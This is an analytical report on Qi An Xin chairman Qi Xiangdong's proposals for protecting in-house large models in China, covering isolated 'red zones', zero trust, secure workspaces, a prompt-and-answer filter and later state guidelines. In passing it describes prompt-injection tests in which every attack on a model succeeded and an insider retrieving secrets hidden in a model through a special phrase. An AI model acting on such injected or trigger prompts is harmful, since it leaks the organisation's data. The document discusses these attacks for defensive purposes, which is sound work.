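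In 2025, manufacturers made in-house models easy to buy by selling Chinese governments and companies machines with DeepSeek already installed. They advertised data security as a benefit. Lenovo and the chip company MetaX shipped more than a thousand of these machines, with prices starting at 50,000 yuan and installation in a few hours, according to ITBear科技资讯. Ready-made settings may prevent some beginners' mistakes, but a few hours is little time to decide which employees may see which documents.

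Buying such a machine also does not stop staff from using public chatbots. The Star reported that Chinese developers kept using relay services to reach American models because these wrote better code, even though capable domestic models were available. If the office of 500 sent three-quarters of its prompts to an in-house model, and the rest were just as likely to be sensitive, about 55 sensitive prompts a day would still go to outside companies, and the office would also have its own server to protect.

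## What Qi wants done, and who should do it

Qi's proposals mainly concern AI models that organisations run on their own servers. Since March 2025 he has asked the state for rules and money, and has asked organisations to protect these models better. He has proposed much less to deal with employees' use of public chatbots.

### Rules and money from the state

On 4 March 2025 Qi called for compulsory data-security requirements for large models. He told Global Times that these would give companies clear guidance on protecting themselves. In the fuller version that 奇安信 published that month, the rules would define who is responsible for a model's security and set technical requirements for the underlying systems, data, application development and daily operation. Neither version includes a penalty or specifies whether a county office with one machine would have to meet the same standard as a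 bank.

He also wanted a special fund for "AI + security" projects. In the interview Ouyang published on 14 March, he said the fund should encourage leading companies to work with cybersecurity firms in fields such as smart cities, energy and finance. He did not say how large the fund should be or who would pay for it.

China already punishes organisations that fail to protect data. In March 2025 the internet regulator in Qinghai province fined a company 50,000 yuan, and the managers and others responsible 10,000 yuan each, because outsiders could enter its office system without authorisation and some of its data had leaked. In Nanchong, Sichuan, an administrative body received only a warning and an order to correct its faults after foreign hackers stole information from a system with a weak password. 奇安信 reported both cases, and neither involved a large model. An unprotected model connected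 to citizens' records would probably break the same laws. Qi's rules would add a specific list of precautions that an inspector could check before any data leaked.

### Checks and alarms inside the organisation

Qi wants organisations to give their networks and data regular "health checks" and to deal with suspicious behaviour as soon as they detect it. According to The Star, the core-data monitoring system he proposed in Fuzhou on 29 April 2025 would raise an alarm and block abnormal access.

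If a labeller who normally opens 200 files a day opens 20,000 in one night, such a system should stop the download and alert somebody. It needs a record of normal work to compare against, though, and a thief who takes only 20 extra files a day might never set it off.

All this is part of what Qi calls defence in depth, a set of barriers arranged so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. His proposal covers devices, applications, data, the model and a protected "red zone". Li Hongliang, who heads Qi An Xin's network security department, explained in 奇安信 how the company built such a defence around its own models in three steps.

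### The red zone

Li's team first separated everything that handles model data from the rest of the network, in a "red zone". This zone holds the labelling and training systems, the knowledge base, the code, the fine-tuned models and users' chat records. It also includes the computers of the engineers who work on them, because a hacker who controls an engineer's laptop can access whatever the engineer can.

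A properly closed red zone would have kept strangers out of the Ollama servers that Qi An Xin's 2025 scan found open. It also stops people at ordinary office computers from browsing the training set. It offers little protection against people who work inside it. Administrators also still need a way in, and in one of Qi An Xin's tests, the attackers reached a client's model through the software that managed its servers. The model's answers also have to leave the zone for anyone to use it.

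### Zero trust and secure workspaces

Many office networks check a user at login and trust that user afterwards. A zero-trust system checks the person, the device and the permission again at each request. Li's version changes permissions as the risk changes. If a contractor's laptop is infected with malware, the system can refuse its next request even though the password is correct.

Zero trust makes a stolen password much less useful, and lets an organisation revoke a departed labeller's access to every system at once. But it can only enforce the permissions people set, so if those allow every labeller to read every personnel file, it will approve every such request.

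The secure workspace limits what people can do with data they are allowed to see. Li's team designed it assuming that neither the employee nor the computer is trustworthy, so a labeller can process files there but can't move them out. Of the measures in Qi's programme, it best addresses Zhang Yong's fear that a thief could carry off ten years of data on a USB stick. It should also stop the labeller from pasting those files into a public chatbot.

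The workspace does not protect a letter that a citizen sends to a clerk by ordinary email, because the letter never enters it. A labeller can also photograph the screen with a phone. The cleaner in the Ministry of State Security's case obtained some of the material by taking photographs, which no restriction on copying files would have prevented.

### The filter on prompts and answers

Qi An Xin calls its filter 大模型卫士, roughly "large-model guard". It checks prompts for injection attacks, checks answers for private data, and logs each conversation so that investigators can trace a leak. It can also apply different rules to different users, so an organisation could let a director see an answer that the filter withholds from an intern. A fine-tuned model cannot reliably make that distinction by itself.

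A filter can easily detect an identity-card number. The phrase "120 days after surgery" would be harder to detect, though it is enough for colleagues to identify the water bureau's deputy section chief. Disguised data is harder still, because a filter might treat it as meaningless text. In Zhang Yong's example, the insider uses a special phrase to retrieve the hidden secrets in compressed form.

Qi An Xin's researchers had recently tested a well-known model with manipulative prompts, and every attack succeeded, which is a good reason not to rely on a model to protect itself. The company gives no comparable figure for its filter, such as the share of attacks it stops or how often it blocks a harmless answer, and says only that the filter runs well in its own offices. Li Jianping, the magazine's editor, was more cautious, writing in the same issue that protection for large models was still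 uncertain and that most Chinese products dealt with only some of the problems.

He also described CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that places a protective layer around the model to keep the system safe even when an attack on the model succeeds. That seems a sounder aim than trying to recognise every malicious prompt, because attackers can keep rewording their prompts.

A filter on an in-house model does not cover what an employee types into a private account on a public chatbot. To address such use, Software Analyst Cyber Research recommended data-loss prevention, software that scans for sensitive text leaving the organisation, and noted that browser controls can limit the use of chatbots. Neither will stop an employee from retyping a paragraph on a personal phone. An organisation that bought all three of Qi An Xin's steps would still need these tools, or at least clear rules and an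 approved chatbot that staff are willing to use.

### More spending and new products in 2026

By June 2026 Qi was also asking for much larger security budgets. Huanqiu's *BCS 2026* (2026) reported him telling the Beijing Cybersecurity Conference that American civilian federal agencies spent at least 15% of their IT budgets on security, compared with less than 2% in China and a world average of 3.05%. At those rates, a Chinese office with an IT budget of 10 million yuan would have to raise its security spending from less than 200,000 yuan to at least 1.5 million to match the American agencies. The American comparison is uneven because it sets one group of government agencies against a whole country, but the world average suggests that China spends comparatively little.

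In the same speech he updated his argument about small data. He said organisations were now connecting AI agents in real time to their concentrated stores of designs and production methods, which created value but also made precise theft easier for insiders and outsiders. An agent can act on what it reads, so an attacker who takes control of one may not need to copy the database first.

Qi An Xin launched five products between 22 and 26 June. 展 and 胡 list them as a threat-analysis "digital expert", an agent security platform, a "digital employee" for security operations, an AI security gateway and QAgent Fabric, a base for developing security software. 王 and 晓风 say the threat-analysis tool opened for free public testing on the first day. It helps analysts study malicious files and identify attackers, and has little direct connection to leaks from a model.

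The gateway may matter more, because it would fill the largest gap in Qi An Xin's 2025 setup if it also covers traffic to outside chatbots. Products of this kind usually inspect traffic between users and AI services. Qi mentioned the gateway in the July interview with Xinhua but did not explain how it works.

In that interview he said that a city should control data throughout the whole process, to protect both privacy and ownership. Qi did not set out the stages, but for the deputy section chief's file this would mean knowing about every copy, from the archive to the labelling software, the test set and the backup, and deleting them all when the time came. His advice varied with the size of the city. He said the largest cities should build security operations centres, regional hub cities should commission tailored defences, and small and medium-sized cities should concentrate on basic network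 security and residents' data.

### What the government told its own offices

On 10 October 2025, two powerful state bodies, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, issued guidelines for large models in government. According to CSET's translation, the guidelines are meant as an orientation and basic reference. They contain no penalties, but a county office is unlikely to ignore them.

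On confidential data, the agencies go further than Qi has in public. Departments have to keep classified information offline and install "guardrails" that prevent staff from entering state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information into unclassified models. This covers staff who carelessly paste in confidential text, a risk that Qi's programme largely misses. The agencies also warn that combining sensitive data can cause a leak, which is close to his argument about small data. For instance, a hundred individually harmless maintenance records might together show where a city's water supply is weakest. Secrecy controls should apply from the choice of a model until its retirement.

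The agencies' main structural remedy is shared systems. Provinces may run models centrally for the offices below them, and cities should follow the province's requirements. Counties should in principle use the higher government's models and computing power rather than build their own. The agencies say this will prevent the security risks of "fragmentation".

Qi's programme helps an organisation defend its own server, but under the guidelines many small offices would not have one. The guidelines' approach suits a county with no security staff and should also be cheaper. However, it concentrates more data in one place, so a successful attack on a province's system could expose records from dozens of counties. Such a system needs the kind of layered defence Qi recommends.

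The two agencies tell departments to define the security duties of everyone who processes data or trains or deploys models, and to sign agreements with users about rights and responsibilities. They do not assign blame in advance, so if a county uploads a personnel file with the wrong permissions and the province's model reveals it, who is responsible depends on what the county and provincial offices agreed.

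Many of the remaining instructions match Qi's. Departments should verify users, control access, detect prompt injection, audit their logs and prepare for emergencies. Before launch, they should test the model and any data connected to it. They should also keep a ledger of the source, type and amount of data used for training, fine-tuning and knowledge bases. Such a ledger would have helped the unnamed agency that lost track of the secrets in its training data. The agencies ask for more money to deploy models but do not mention a security fund like the one Qi proposed.

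### Binding rules since 2025

China has introduced several binding rules on generative AI since Qi made his proposals, but none is the compulsory code for large-model security that he described. The labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 require providers to mark AI-generated content, which helps against deception but does not prevent leaks.

The rules for face recognition are closer to what Qi wants. Since June 2025, organisations that use it have had to protect their systems with measures such as encryption, security audits, access control and intrusion detection. They must also register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. Requiring similar measures for large models would give Qi much of what he asked for.

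In his June speech, Qi drew attention to the revised Cybersecurity Law, which came into force in January 2026. The March 2025 draft strengthened legal liability and increased penalties for security failures in general. More law on AI may follow, since China's Supreme Court announced a faster legislative process in March 2026, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. However, the questions it singled out for the courts were the originality of AI-generated content and the legality of training data.

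There is no good evidence that Qi caused any of this. The guidelines name no adviser, and neither CSET's introduction nor the reports of Qi's speeches connect him to them. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law was in its second round of public comment on 28 March 2025, so work on it had begun before that month's proposals. Other delegates were also asking for AI rules. Zhang Yi, a lawyer and fellow CPPCC member, wanted a law that graded AI uses by risk, and the chip engineer Deng Zhonghan wanted data sorted by type and sensitivity. The October guidelines include grading of both data and models. Qi may have had some influence in private, but the resemblance between his proposals and the guidelines does not prove that he did.

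### The seller's interest

Qi recommends what his company, Qi An Xin, sells. In his Wuhan speech on 27 March 2025, he predicted growth in data security, zero trust and secure workspaces. Thirteen days later, the company launched a zero-trust gateway for small and medium-sized businesses. In the April issue of its magazine, it also announced a zero-trust contract with a large state-owned energy company.

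His proposals to the state would also help sales. 数世咨询 (2025), a Chinese consultancy that interviewed suppliers of protection for large models, found that demand came mainly from compliance. A compulsory rule would therefore bring in customers, and a special fund could help them pay. Qi complained in June 2026 that Chinese institutions treated compliance as sufficient and were poor at resisting real attacks. His compulsory code could make that habit worse if inspectors only counted products. It would be more useful if they also tested whether an attacker could get the data out, and he does propose regular testing.

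Qi's defenders can point out that people with nothing to sell describe similar dangers. QiAnXin reported that in early March 2025, four official bodies that track software flaws and cyber threats warned about unauthorised access to Ollama. The industry ministry's platform also warned that criminals were using fake DeepSeek installation tools to plant malware that could steal sensitive information and spread into internal networks. Lin Jie and Wang Jiasheng (2025) of Tongji University list leakage among the main data risks of large models. Wei Guanghui and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at an industry ministry laboratory, propose assessing a model's risks according to the business it serves.

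This reply strongly supports Qi's claim that the danger is real. It gives weaker support to his claim that most institutions are careless, because none of these warnings measures carelessness, and it does not show that his products are the right solution. Zero trust does have outside support, including from a security executive whom Software Analyst Cyber Research quotes. The government guidelines require identity checks and access control but do not mention zero trust or secure workspaces by name.

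Some of the most useful precautions cost little. An administrator can close an open Ollama server by changing a setting, a personnel office can cancel a former contractor's access the same afternoon, and a county can use the province's model instead of running its own. Qi's more expensive controls make most sense for an organisation that has already taken these steps and still has to let many people work with concentrated, valuable data.
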